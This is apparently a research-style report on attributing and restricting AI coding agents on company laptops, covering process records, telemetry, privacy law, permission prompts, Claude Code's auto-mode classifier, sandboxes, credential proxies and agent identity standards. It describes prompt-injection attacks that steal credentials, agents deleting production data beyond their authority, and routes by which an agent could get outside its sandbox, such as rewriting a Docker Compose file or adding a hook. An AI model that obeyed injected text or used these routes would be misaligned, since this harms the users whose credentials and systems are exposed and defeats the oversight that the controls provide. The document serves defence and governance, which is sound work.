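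An alert shows that Defender judged some text to be an injection at a particular step, but not that the agent would have obeyed it. The method also relies on the agent's software to call the hook, so it works only with agents that offer hooks and that Microsoft supports. These are currently Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, whereas Microsoft can detect 60 types of local agent.

### Process records and CrowdStrike's demonstrations

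EDR software gets its records from the operating system, so they do not depend on what the agent reports. Because they include each process's parent, they would show Claude Code among the ancestors of the process that made the 14:31 deletion, but not of the one that made the 14:40 deletion.

These records don't show why a command ran. They also miss some actions, because agents can edit files and send web requests from inside their own process, which Canale and Soulis point out leaves no child process to record. If the agent is an extension in a code editor such as VS Code, its commands descend from the editor, and so do the commands the engineer types in the built-in terminal. An investigator would have to tell them apart by the processes in between or by the agent's own telemetry.

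CrowdStrike argues that the endpoint is the right place to watch agents, and it staged two attacks at its conference in September 2026 to support this. In the first, an engineer's Claude Code followed a link to a GitHub discussion containing a hidden instruction to load a skill and send out the engineer's Amazon credentials. CrowdStrike's software blocked the transfer. The second attack used the plugin with the credential-stealing MCP server. Nobody had misled the model, so a product that inspected only prompts would have missed the attack. According to CrowdStrike, its software caught this theft too.

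The argument behind the second demonstration is sound even without the demonstration, because a check on what the model reads cannot reveal what a separate program does. But both demonstrations are weak evidence that the product works. CrowdStrike chose the attacks, ran them on its own stage and reported that its software stopped every attempt. It gave no figures for attacks missed or for ordinary work blocked by mistake. Both attacks also ended in an obvious theft, whereas most questions of attribution concern actions that would be normal for either the engineer or the agent.

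### Marks in commits

By default, Claude Code adds a line to each commit message that names the model as a co-author. This evidence takes little effort to collect and lasts as long as the repository. GitGuardian used these lines to compare leaked credentials in agents' commits with those in all public commits.

The agent's software writes the line as ordinary text, and Farrag and Saber note that a setting can remove it. A change without the line may therefore still include an agent's work. If the line is there, an agent probably helped, but the line doesn't show how much of the change the agent wrote or whether the engineer read it. When Claude Code replies to a colleague's review comments, it posts under the engineer's account, and only a label in the text distinguishes the reply from one the engineer wrote.

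*AgenTag* (2026) tries to identify agents from the style of their commits and descriptions. Its motivating case is a developer who runs an agent locally and submits the result under a personal account. Some of the "human" pull requests used to test the method may themselves be agents' work, and the study had to estimate how many. A writing-style score may help researchers measure how common agents are, but it would be poor grounds for accusing one engineer, and it can't show whether an agent or its user deleted a server.

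### Practical difficulties

The 45 sessions that Khan and K S studied produced 102,233 raw records and 20,577 tool executions, or about 2,300 records and 460 executions per session. These sessions were long, with 42% spread over more than a day, and may not be typical. If 1,000 engineers each ran one such session a week, the company would collect about 2.3 million records weekly. Claude Code only supplies the events, so the company also needs a system to store and search them, and rules for which ones need attention.

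Those rules will often fire on ordinary work, because engineers and their agents delete test servers, read configuration files and install packages all day. A command is not suspicious just because an agent ran it. Attribution is more useful after something has gone wrong, when the investigator already knows which action matters.

The logs can also expose credentials. Khan and K S found text resembling credentials in 1,326 records, in 16 of the 45 sessions. Many of these may be false alarms, but 208 were high-confidence matches. Those 208 came from only five distinct tokens, so a few secrets had been copied many times. A company that gathers all its transcripts in one place also gathers those copies, and anyone who can search the logs can use them. Telemetry with tool details can also capture secrets, such as a password in a command, though on a smaller scale.

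The records have further gaps when an employee uses a coding agent at work through a private subscription. Settings installed on the company's laptop should still apply, but the export would identify the employee by a private email address. For Cowork, Anthropic's *Monitoring* says the export is available only on Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic keeps its own records for 30 days, or for five years if a consumer has agreed to let it train on the data. But the company has no contract under which to ask for those records, because the customer is the employee.

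*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same split on a larger scale. The service an agent acts on can see the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The model's provider knows the account but has no efficient way to find the right session. In one case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in an evaluation it was running. It became clear that the evaluation had produced the attack only when the two investigations connected.

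### Legal limits on watching employees

A log that separates an agent's actions from an engineer's also records what the engineer does. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that can be linked to a person, even if the company keeps it to monitor the software.

Article 5 of the GDPR allows a company to collect only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. Data collected for security may not be reused for an incompatible purpose. Article 13 requires the company to tell employees what it collects, why, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it will keep it. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees, Article 35 requires the company to assess that risk beforehand. Employees' consent is rarely a safe legal basis, because they may not feel free to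 refuse their employer.

Claude Code's settings provide a concrete example for considering which records an organisation needs. Commands and commit identifiers would be enough to attribute four of the five actions in the invented hour, and process records would cover most of the fifth. Attributing the actions doesn't require the text of prompts, in which an engineer may have mentioned an illness or complained about a manager. Continuously exporting whole conversations would be much harder to justify than opening one transcript after an incident.

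Recording less can also make actions harder to attribute. Khan and K S built a prototype that records an agent's actions without storing prompts, command text or output. Its records contained no credentials and took up a fifth of the space of the originals. But a record without command text could show only that the agent ran something at 14:31, so the company would still need another source to connect that action with server A.

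Some of the data has little to do with security. Claude Code's export records active time, separating the user's typing and reading from the agent's work. A manager could use this to compare how long engineers spend at their keyboards. A company that only wants to attribute actions can export events without these measurements.

France has additional rules. Article L1121-1 of the Labour Code allows restrictions on employees' rights only if they are justified by the task and proportionate to the aim. Under Article L1222-4, an employer may not collect personal information about an employee through a system the employee did not know about beforehand. In companies with at least 50 employees, Article L2312-38 requires the employer to inform and consult the works council, the *comité social et économique*, before deciding to introduce a means of monitoring employees' activity. The council's opinion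 does not bind the employer.

These duties would probably cover telemetry, collected transcripts and Defender's checks on prompts, since each can reveal what an employee is doing. Canale and Soulis's detector scans the laptop before it records that the user has acknowledged its on-screen notice, so a French employer would still have to inform staff before the first scan.

In December 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, enforced these limits against ordinary monitoring software. It fined a property company €40,000, partly for using a program that measured periods without keyboard or mouse activity and took regular screenshots of employees' computers. A log that breaks the rules may still be admissible in court. In December 2023 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that judges may admit unfairly obtained evidence if it is indispensable to proving a claim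 and the intrusion is strictly proportionate. An employer that skipped the notice would have to argue both points, and could still be fined.

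## Restricting agents on the laptop

To limit agents before they act, a company first has to decide which ones employees may run. It can ban agents, approve a list of them, or leave them running and tell employees about the policy. It can then restrict what the permitted agents do, with limits that range from an on-screen confirmation prompt to a separate virtual machine.

### Bans, approved lists and notices

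A ban is quick to announce and requires no review of individual products. It makes most sense where laptops hold data that must never leave the company. Samsung allowed ChatGPT in 2023, then imposed a ban after three engineers submitted source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting within about twenty days (Bello and Hastings, 2026, *Governing Bring Your Own AI*).

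The main objection to bans is that they lead employees to use AI where the company cannot see it. Canale and Soulis argue that employees will turn to personal devices or web interfaces, and that the company will then lose even the partial view it had. This is plausible, since many employees admit in surveys to hiding their AI use, but the surveys do not show whether bans caused them to hide it.

Bello and Hastings reach a similar conclusion with a model that ranks companies on five levels, from an outright ban to continuous monitoring. The model concerns personal chatbot accounts rather than agents, and it rests on assumptions more than on measurements. It calculates the remaining gap in control as:

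gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × c)

Here c is the share of seven kinds of security software that the company uses, such as tools that scan outgoing data or block websites. The starting value of 0.77 comes from assuming that only a quarter of the protection in existing risk frameworks is enforceable when the employee owns the account.

In the model, a company at the ban level has a written policy but no security software, so c is zero and the gap stays at 0.77. A company with all seven kinds of software has a gap of 0.08. The finding that prohibition leaves risk near the baseline therefore follows from how the model defines a ban. If the company enforced its ban with one of the seven, such as a web gateway that blocks AI services, the gap would be 0.67. The model supports the claim that an unenforced ban does little, but it can't be used to judge how well an enforced one works.

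An enforced ban would remove the best-known agents but leave the ones that are hardest to detect. Application control software, which blocks programs the company has not permitted, can stop `claude.exe`, and a web proxy can block Anthropic's API. But developers still need Python, so neither would reliably stop a home-made agent that reaches its model through a reseller.

An approved list gives employees a permitted way to do the same work. The company can agree terms with the provider, deploy its own settings and collect telemetry. However, someone has to review each product, and again when an update adds an agent mode. The list also doesn't stop employees from running unapproved agents unless the company enforces it.

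Canale and Soulis chose to inform employees instead. When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent with medium or high confidence, a window opens on the employee's screen. It lists the agents found, marks each as approved or not, and links to the company's AI policy and a contact address. The window has no close button, and its only button doesn't work until the employee ticks a box. Microsoft Windows then logs which version of the text the employee accepted. If the agent is still there at the next hourly scan, the window opens again.

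The notice can tell well-meaning employees that a policy exists, whereas Microsoft's discovery feature runs silently. Canale and Soulis concede that repeated notices may tire people. They also warn that the log entry does not prove anyone read the text, because any program running under the employee's account can write one. An agent could write one too. Their experiment tested only detection, so it does not show whether the notice changes what people do.

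A company can combine these approaches. Canale and Soulis recommend first running the detector silently so the company can complete its approved list before any notice appears.

An approved agent still has its user's access, so David C's advice to limit what a misled model can do also applies to it. Claude Code offers several such limits, of which the permission prompt is the weakest.

### Permission prompts

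Even in Manual mode, Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `git status`, without asking. When it does ask, the user can refuse, approve the action once, or allow it from then on, which saves a rule. Users can also write rules that block an action or make Claude Code ask every time, and Claude Code checks the blocking rules first.

An approval prompt controls whether a command starts, but not what it does next. Someone who approves `npm install` sees only that command, but the installation may run scripts from dozens of packages with the user's full rights. *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a guide for developers, uses this example to explain why rules that check a command's text cannot stop such scripts.

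People also stop reading the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do refuse when a question seems worth reading. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all the checks.

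A high approval rate could just mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so engineers on their own laptops may be more careful. Even so, the decline during a session is consistent with people tiring of the prompts.

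### Auto mode

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic, unless a setting says otherwise or the model does not support it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the path of an action:

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. It sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command.
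2. It allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without further review.
3. It sends other actions to the classifier, a second language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might justify a bad action, or the material the agent has read, which might contain an injection.
4. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions.
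5. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for | 52 | Allowed the action | 17% |
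| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed the attempt | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for accidents like the PocketOS deletion, but it represents only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. These rates are also for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

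In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would still have let 110 through. Anthropic designed this study and published it to justify the new default, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest design flaws to explain.

Outside testers have also got attacks past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.

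In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran with no permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves, not auto mode. The testers had tuned the attacks to an older Claude model, and attacks written for the new ones might succeed more often.

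A stress test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found a much higher miss rate. It ran auto mode on Sonnet 4.6 through 128 scenarios that varied the risk and the number of things an action could affect. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81%. This is partly because it does not review every action, but it still missed 70.3% of those that go to the classifier. The summary is second-hand and the test used an older model, but the gap between 17% and 81% suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on which actions the testers choose.

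Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also describes the classifier as a check on each action rather than an isolation boundary. A command that the classifier allows runs with the user's full rights, as it would if a person had approved it.

### Central settings

A company can deploy managed settings for Claude Code through its Claude account or as a file sent by its laptop management software. Administrators can use these settings to set the starting permission mode, turn off auto mode, require the sandbox, and block particular files or commands. Blocking rules apply in every permission mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. The University of Vermont tells its users that they cannot override blocking rules in managed settings.

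Anthropic notes that a rule against a command matches the command as written. A rule that blocks `curl`, a common download tool, would not stop a Python script from fetching the same page.

Managed settings can also restrict which MCP servers start, but they do not reduce what a permitted local server can access once it is running. Anthropic checks the connectors in its public directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security, so the employer has to judge for itself which servers to permit.

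Employees can still loosen some central settings. Claude Code combines the sandbox folder lists set by the company, the project and the user. When two file-reading rules overlap, it applies the one with the narrower path, so an engineer could reopen a folder inside a home folder that the company had closed. To prevent this, an administrator has to turn on a setting that accepts only the company's exceptions. A similar setting covers internet addresses.

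Managed settings for Claude Code do not affect Cursor or Codex, which need their own, and a home-made agent may have no settings. Limits that an agent's own software enforces have also failed, which is the main reason to add limits that the operating system enforces.

### The built-in sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox restricts the shell commands the agent runs and every process those commands start. An installation script that `npm install` runs therefore has the same limits as the command itself. Seatbelt, a part of macOS, enforces these limits on Macs, and a tool called bubblewrap enforces them on Linux.

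The sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. To reach a new internet address, a command needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the classifier. Anthropic says commands can still read the entire computer by default, except certain denied directories. According to *Claude Code Sandboxing*, SSH keys and Amazon credentials remain readable, and commands inherit any tokens in the environment variables.

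The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out an SSH key, while one with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Under the default settings, if an agent can read a key, only the network limit stops it from sending that key to an attacker's server. That limit checks the domain name but does not inspect the encrypted content. If a user allows `github.com` for ordinary work, a misled agent might be able to publish data there.

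Several parts of Claude Code run outside the sandbox, including its file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic says that blocking a path in the sandbox does not stop the Read tool, and that the sandbox's list of addresses does not limit the web tool. Even with the sandbox on, an agent could read a key with the Read tool and send it out with the web tool, unless a permission rule, the user or the classifier stopped it.

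Shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it is configured to exit. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, subject to the session's permission rules. Strict sandbox mode prevents this retry.

On Windows, the sandbox works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 2). A company that moves its agents there can restrict them but may lose track of them, because detection tools have trouble monitoring activity inside WSL 2.

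In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, and people may read the remaining ones more carefully. The figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. The reduction also matters less now that auto mode has replaced most prompts by default.

### An invented example: tightening the sandbox

Suppose an engineer uses Claude Code on a Mac to work on the code for a small online shop, stored in `~/work/shop`. The project's `.env` file contains the password for a test database. The home folder also contains SSH keys, Amazon credentials, a payroll project, and Node.js, the program that runs the shop's tests. An environment variable holds a GitHub token.

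The engineer has turned on the sandbox and now makes five changes:

1. The project's settings file blocks reading from the home folder and then allows the project folder again. The second rule uses a dot, which means "this project" in that file. In the engineer's personal settings, the same dot would mean Claude Code's own settings folder, and the project would stay blocked.
2. The sandbox's credentials setting blocks reading `.env` and removes the GitHub token from the environment before each command runs. Arrange Act Assert, a site for developers, recommends starting with this setting. It can also mask a credential, so that commands see a stand-in value.
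3. Permission rules block Claude Code's file tools from the same credentials and from the payroll project, since the first two changes affect only shell commands.
4. The engineer's personal settings turn on strict sandbox mode and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start.
5. The company's managed settings allow connections only to npm's registry, and block other addresses without asking.

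The table shows what a shell command can reach at each stage.

| | Sandbox off | Default sandbox | Tightened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's code | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change |
| `.env` file | Read and change | Read and change | Cannot read |
| SSH keys and Amazon credentials | Read and change | Read | No access |
| Payroll project | Read and change | Read | No access |
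| GitHub token in the environment | Available | Available | Removed |
| npm's registry | Open | After approval | Open |
| Other internet addresses | Open | After approval | Blocked |

The default sandbox protects the payroll project from changes but still lets a command read it. After the engineer tightens the settings, a malicious package would find no credentials in the usual places and could not contact its author's server directly. But several ordinary tasks would also stop working:

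- The tests cannot start, because Node.js is in the blocked home folder. The engineer can allow that one folder again.
- Tests that use the database fail, because they cannot read the password. The engineer can unblock `.env`, which is a small risk if the password opens only a disposable test database.
- `npm install` may fail when it tries to save downloads in the home folder. It needs permission to write there.
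- `git push` fails, because the command has neither a credential nor a connection to GitHub. The engineer can push by hand or let git run outside the sandbox.
- Commands that deploy the shop to Amazon's cloud fail, which the engineer may prefer.

The strict setup in makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* has to allow access to the folders of several programming tools and to the database's local connection. It also lets git commands run outside the sandbox, because agents sometimes need to combine or reorder changes.

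Exceptions that let a command run outside the sandbox are the riskiest, because the command then has the user's full access. Anthropic gives the example of Docker Compose, a tool that starts programs listed in a project file. An agent could rewrite that file inside the sandbox, then use Docker Compose to start programs of its choice outside the sandbox.

After these changes, any local MCP server the engineer has connected still has full access to the home folder and the internet.

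### Containers and virtual machines

To put the file tools, MCP servers and hooks behind one boundary as well, a company has to run the whole Claude Code process inside it. Anthropic describes three main ways to do this on a laptop:

- The sandbox runtime applies the built-in sandbox's mechanisms to the entire process. It is still a beta research preview. Claude Code needs to write to its own settings folder, so the user has to protect the configuration files there. Otherwise the agent could add a hook that runs without the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts.
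- A container has its own files and sees only the folders that someone connects to it. Anthropic publishes an example for developers with a firewall that blocks every address not on a list.
- A virtual machine also has its own kernel, the core of an operating system. It provides the strongest separation of the three.

Any boundary leaves some risks in place. An agent with internet access can still leak whatever it can read, and one that can write to the project can still damage the code. Isolation also doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model's provider.

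The only form of isolation Claude Code can enforce is its built-in sandbox. If a company wants everyone to run the agent in a container, it has to prevent employees from installing it outside the container, using application control or device management, the same tools it would use to ban the agent.

Few companies seem to isolate agents. Columbus reports a July 2026 VentureBeat survey of 116 enterprises, in which 18% isolated their highest-risk agents. Only 8% of the enterprises both isolated agents and enforced limits on what they may do. Because the sample is small, the true share that isolates could be anywhere from one in eight to somewhat above a quarter, even if the respondents were typical. The survey covered AI agents in general, so the share for coding agents on laptops could be quite different.

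Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said at CrowdStrike's conference that containers "are not adequate as a security boundary for an agent" and that enforcement belongs "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning". Amazon was the first company to help CrowdStrike design its agent-security product, so Moses was speaking in support of a partner.

The concern is technically sound because ordinary containers share the host computer's kernel, and a program that exploits a flaw in it may be able to break out. A virtual machine is safer for software that may be malicious. In the recorded accidents, however, agents mostly did damage with access they already had. If PocketOS had run its agent in a container that held the same Railway token and could connect to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the database.

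## Giving agents narrower credentials and identities of their own

Other remedies change the credential, so that an agent has less to misuse wherever it runs. A company can store the credential where the agent cannot read it. It can also issue tokens that cover one task and soon expire, or register each agent under an identity separate from the employee's.

### Attaching the secret outside the agent's environment

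A credential proxy is a program that sits between an agent and an outside service and adds the secret to requests on their way out. Claude Code's cloud sessions use one to reach GitHub. Suppose an agent in such a session has fixed a bug on a branch and runs `git push`:

1. The session's virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session. Anthropic keeps the engineer's GitHub credential encrypted on its own servers.
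2. Git sends the push to Anthropic's proxy and identifies itself with the session's credential.
3. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the push. It refuses any request to delete a branch and accepts only pushes to branches, so the agent cannot push a tag (a label that often marks a release).
4. If the push passes, the proxy attaches the GitHub credential and forwards everything to GitHub.
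5. GitHub applies the repository's branch rules and accepts or refuses the push.

When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, it described a stricter third step, in which the proxy let a session push only to its configured branch. According to its current documentation, GitHub's rules determine which branches a session can push to. A session can bypass any rule that the engineer can, so a repository administrator's session may be able to change the main branch directly.

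A malicious package in the virtual machine could not steal the GitHub credential, because the credential is not there. The package could still use the session's credential to push bad code to a branch until the session ended.

Companies can build similar proxies for other services. Anthropic recommends this and notes that the proxy can also log every request and block addresses that are not on a list. The main difficulty is encryption, because a proxy that only forwards an encrypted connection cannot read the request or add a credential to it. The company can have the proxy decrypt the traffic, but it must then install a certificate that the agent's programs trust. It must also handle programs that ignore proxy settings, as the `fetch` function in Node.js does by default.

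The alternative is to give the agent a tool, such as an MCP server, that makes authenticated calls for it. This protects the secret only if the tool runs outside the agent's boundary, and a local MCP server running under the employee's account does not.

### A vault for secrets on the laptop

In May 2026 the password-manager company 1Password released an integration with OpenAI's Codex that keeps secrets in a vault. According to TechInformed, Codex connects to a 1Password MCP server and can use it to create a set of variables, list their names and start applications that use them. The server never returns the values to Codex. 1Password passes them to the application when it starts, does not write them to disk, and makes them available only while the application runs. Engineers who use the vault no longer need to keep passwords in a `.env` file.

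However, the application does receive the passwords, and a coding agent can usually edit the application. If a database connection failed, the agent might add a line that prints the settings, including the password, and then read the output. The vault makes accidental exposure much less likely, but it is a weaker barrier than a proxy on another machine.

Both arrangements work well against theft, because malware such as the "s1ngularity" packages would find fewer keys on developers' disks. But neither limits what an agent does with the access it has, a point that David Girvin, a researcher at the software company Sumo Logic, made about vaults to TechInformed. If a proxy had attached the Railway token to every request, PocketOS's agent could have sent the same deletion request without seeing the token. A proxy rule against deletions would have stopped the request, but only if someone had thought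 to add the rule beforehand.

### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

An engineer's saved login identifies only the engineer, so an agent that uses it impersonates the engineer. OAuth token exchange, a standard published in 2020, offers a way to avoid this. A program exchanges one token for another that can name both the person it is acting for (the *subject*) and the program itself (the *actor*).

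A company can also have its identity provider, the system that signs employees in to their work applications, decide which applications an agent may reach. A draft standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), describes how to do this. According to Ganesan, identity providers for businesses have adopted it for agents, and the Model Context Protocol uses it to let companies control connections centrally.

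Recall the invented hour in which an agent deleted test server A at 14:31 and the engineer deleted test server B at 14:40. If the cloud service accepted these tokens, the agent's deletion would go as follows:

1. The engineer signs in to the identity provider in the morning, and the agent's harness receives proof of that login.
2. When the agent needs to delete the server, the harness sends the provider the engineer's proof of login as the subject and the agent's own credential as the actor. It also names the cloud service.
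3. The provider checks the company's policy. If coding agents may not use the cloud service, the request ends here, even though the engineer may use it. Otherwise the provider returns a signed statement.
4. The harness presents the statement to the cloud service, which issues an access token. In this example, the token permits changes to test servers only and expires after ten minutes.
5. The agent deletes server A with the token.

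The draft already requires proof of the person's login. Presenting the agent's credential alongside it as the actor is Ganesan's proposal, which relies on what token exchange already allows. The log could then distinguish the two deletions:

| Time | Log when both use the engineer's login | Log when the agent has a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| 14:31 | The engineer's account deleted test server A | Claude Code, acting for the engineer, deleted test server A |
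| 14:40 | The engineer's account deleted test server B | The engineer's account deleted test server B |

This works only if the cloud service records the actor in its log. The 14:40 entry is also ambiguous if the engineer's own cloud login remains open on the laptop, because an agent that used that login would appear as the engineer. An entry without an actor therefore does not prove that a person acted.

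Short token lifetimes also affect the artefacts an agent creates, such as scripts. The script that read 300 customer documents at 14:52 could have used a delegated token, and Claude Code would then have appeared in the log. If the agent had scheduled the script to run that night, the token would have expired by then and the script would have failed. Expiry would keep a forgotten job from running for years, but an engineer who needed the job might give it a permanent key.

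A thief can still use a short-lived bearer token until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another OAuth standard, ties a token to a private key that the program must use with each request, so the token alone is useless. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. On a laptop, the protection depends on where the key is stored, because malware that can read both the token and the key from the disk can use them together.

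In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) object that a token's contents stay fixed after the service issues it, whereas an agent chooses new actions as it works. They add that if a coding agent passes part of a task to an agent that handles bug reports, the second agent needs another token nested in the chain. They propose instead checking each request against a live record of who has delegated what to whom, with conditions such as a time limit or a particular network. Each further delegation must be narrower than the one before. They support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic data sets, but not with a trial in a company.

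### Registered identities for agents

A company needs an identity for an agent before it can name the agent as the one that took an action. Amazon's CJ Moses argued at CrowdStrike's conference that identity systems have had two categories for decades, humans and computers, and that "you need now a third".

CrowdStrike (2026) announced its Agentic Identity Provider on 2 September. When the company's Falcon Guardian software discovers an agent, the identity provider adds it to a central directory and gives it an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The provider issues the agent a token for each task instead of permanent credentials, and limits the token's access and duration to the minimum needed. It also links every action to the person or program behind the agent. Columbus describes a demonstration in which the software found and registered an engineer's Claude agent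 without anyone enrolling it.

Automatic registration helps keep a list of agents, but it does not show that anyone approved them. At the Fortune 500 company that had approved 300 agents, it could have registered 18,000. CrowdStrike decides on access separately, in a system it calls Continuous Identity. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike gives AI agents an identity provider* (2026) describes the new product as filling a gap in that system. The customer still has to decide what each kind of agent may do. CrowdStrike published no test results with the announcement, which warns that some of the features it discusses are unreleased.

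Microsoft's equivalent, Entra Agent ID, is now generally available. An administrator starts with a blueprint, a template for a class of agents, and each identity created from it can have its own access rights. In an earlier post about the preview, Microsoft said that disabling a blueprint immediately shuts down every agent based on it. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* shows that administrators can filter the sign-in logs by agent type, so they can separate agents' sign-ins from people's.

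Microsoft says every agent identity also needs at least one sponsor. Much like an employee's manager, the sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and helps decide what it can access and whether to keep it. Technical administrators, whom Microsoft calls owners, handle setup and credentials.

Agents built on Microsoft's own platforms, such as Copilot Studio, can receive an identity automatically. Claude Code is not built on those platforms, so if an engineer installs it from npm, someone would presumably have to set up an identity for it and make sure it used that identity instead of the engineer's login.

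### The state of standards work

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. It invited comments between February and April 2026 on a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the resulting demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, says that the centre is still seeking views on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration is the best way forward. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's replacement for "AI".)

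NIST has published some guidance in the meantime. In an August blog post, it warned against giving local agents an employee's account, because such agents can impersonate the employee and act with broad access, and because companies struggle to keep a central list of them. It still expected local agents to remain in use, since many developers prefer to work on their own machines, and recommended running them in a restricted harness or a sandbox. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. In October it added Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in the series.

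Other bodies are working on the same problem. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025 and answered a US government request for advice on agent security in March 2026. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials that could be tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases. Ganesan lists four further proposals, all unfinished drafts, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards.

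NIST says that companies can already issue short-lived tokens limited to one service and a narrow set of actions. There is still no agreed way for any agent to prove its identity to any service.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed one way to give agents narrower credentials and identities of their own in November 2026. The design starts from four types of failure drawn from five cases, including the GitHub MCP demonstration and the Shai-Hulud worm.

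| Failure class | What goes wrong | Ganesan's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | Any program on the laptop can read a credential and use it anywhere | Private keys that never leave secure hardware, with a separate key for each agent and service |
| Controls inside the agent | Text that misleads the agent can also switch off its safeguards | A separate program that checks and signs requests |
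| Over-broad scope | A credential permits far more than the task needs and lasts far longer | A mandate, signed by a person, that lists what the agent may do |
| Missing attribution | Services cannot tell the agent from its user, and nothing shows who authorised the action | Signed records that link each action to the agent and the person |

Ganesan's design is modelled on the passkey, which replaces a password with a private key on the user's device. The browser controls which website each key works for, so a fake website cannot obtain a usable login response. An agent cannot use an ordinary passkey, because each use requires a human gesture, such as touching a fingerprint reader. Instead, a background program called the Agent Authenticator holds the agent's keys and can use them without that gesture, within limits that a person has set.

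Suppose an engineer wants an agent to release new versions of one package, and the package registry supports the design:

1. The Authenticator creates a key for this agent and this registry in the laptop's security chip.
2. The engineer reads a draft mandate in plain language and signs it with a personal passkey. It permits the agent to publish one package, requires fresh approval for every release, and expires after a week.
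3. The agent asks to publish version 2.4. The harness, not the model, tells the Authenticator which website the connection leads to. If injected text had sent the agent to an imitation of the registry, the Authenticator would have no key for that address.
4. The Authenticator checks the request against the mandate and sends a summary to the engineer's phone.
5. The engineer approves with the passkey. The approval covers this release only, so nobody can reuse it for another.
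6. The Authenticator signs the request and records the action. The registry checks the signature, the mandate and the approval, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

The agent could skip steps 4 and 5 for routine actions that the mandate allowed. If the session moved to the cloud, the cloud agent would receive a new key and a mandate no broader than the original. The first key would stay on the laptop, unlike the GitHub token that Claude Code's `/web-setup` command copies to Anthropic.

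The action records include refusals as well as successes. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the record before it, so deleting or changing one breaks the chain. The Authenticator also sends the latest fingerprint to the service with each request, so the service has its own evidence. An administrator could stop the Authenticator, but the gap would be detectable. These records would be stronger evidence than telemetry from the agent's own software, though only for actions that need a credential. A record of the agent deleting a local file, for example, would still depend on the harness.

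Ganesan has not yet fully implemented the design and reports no tests of speed, usability or security. Based on his or her own reading of the five incidents, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two. The judgement about Shai-Hulud, for instance, depends on a person approving every release. If the engineer also kept an old publishing token for manual releases that the registry still accepted, the worm could steal that token and spread as before.

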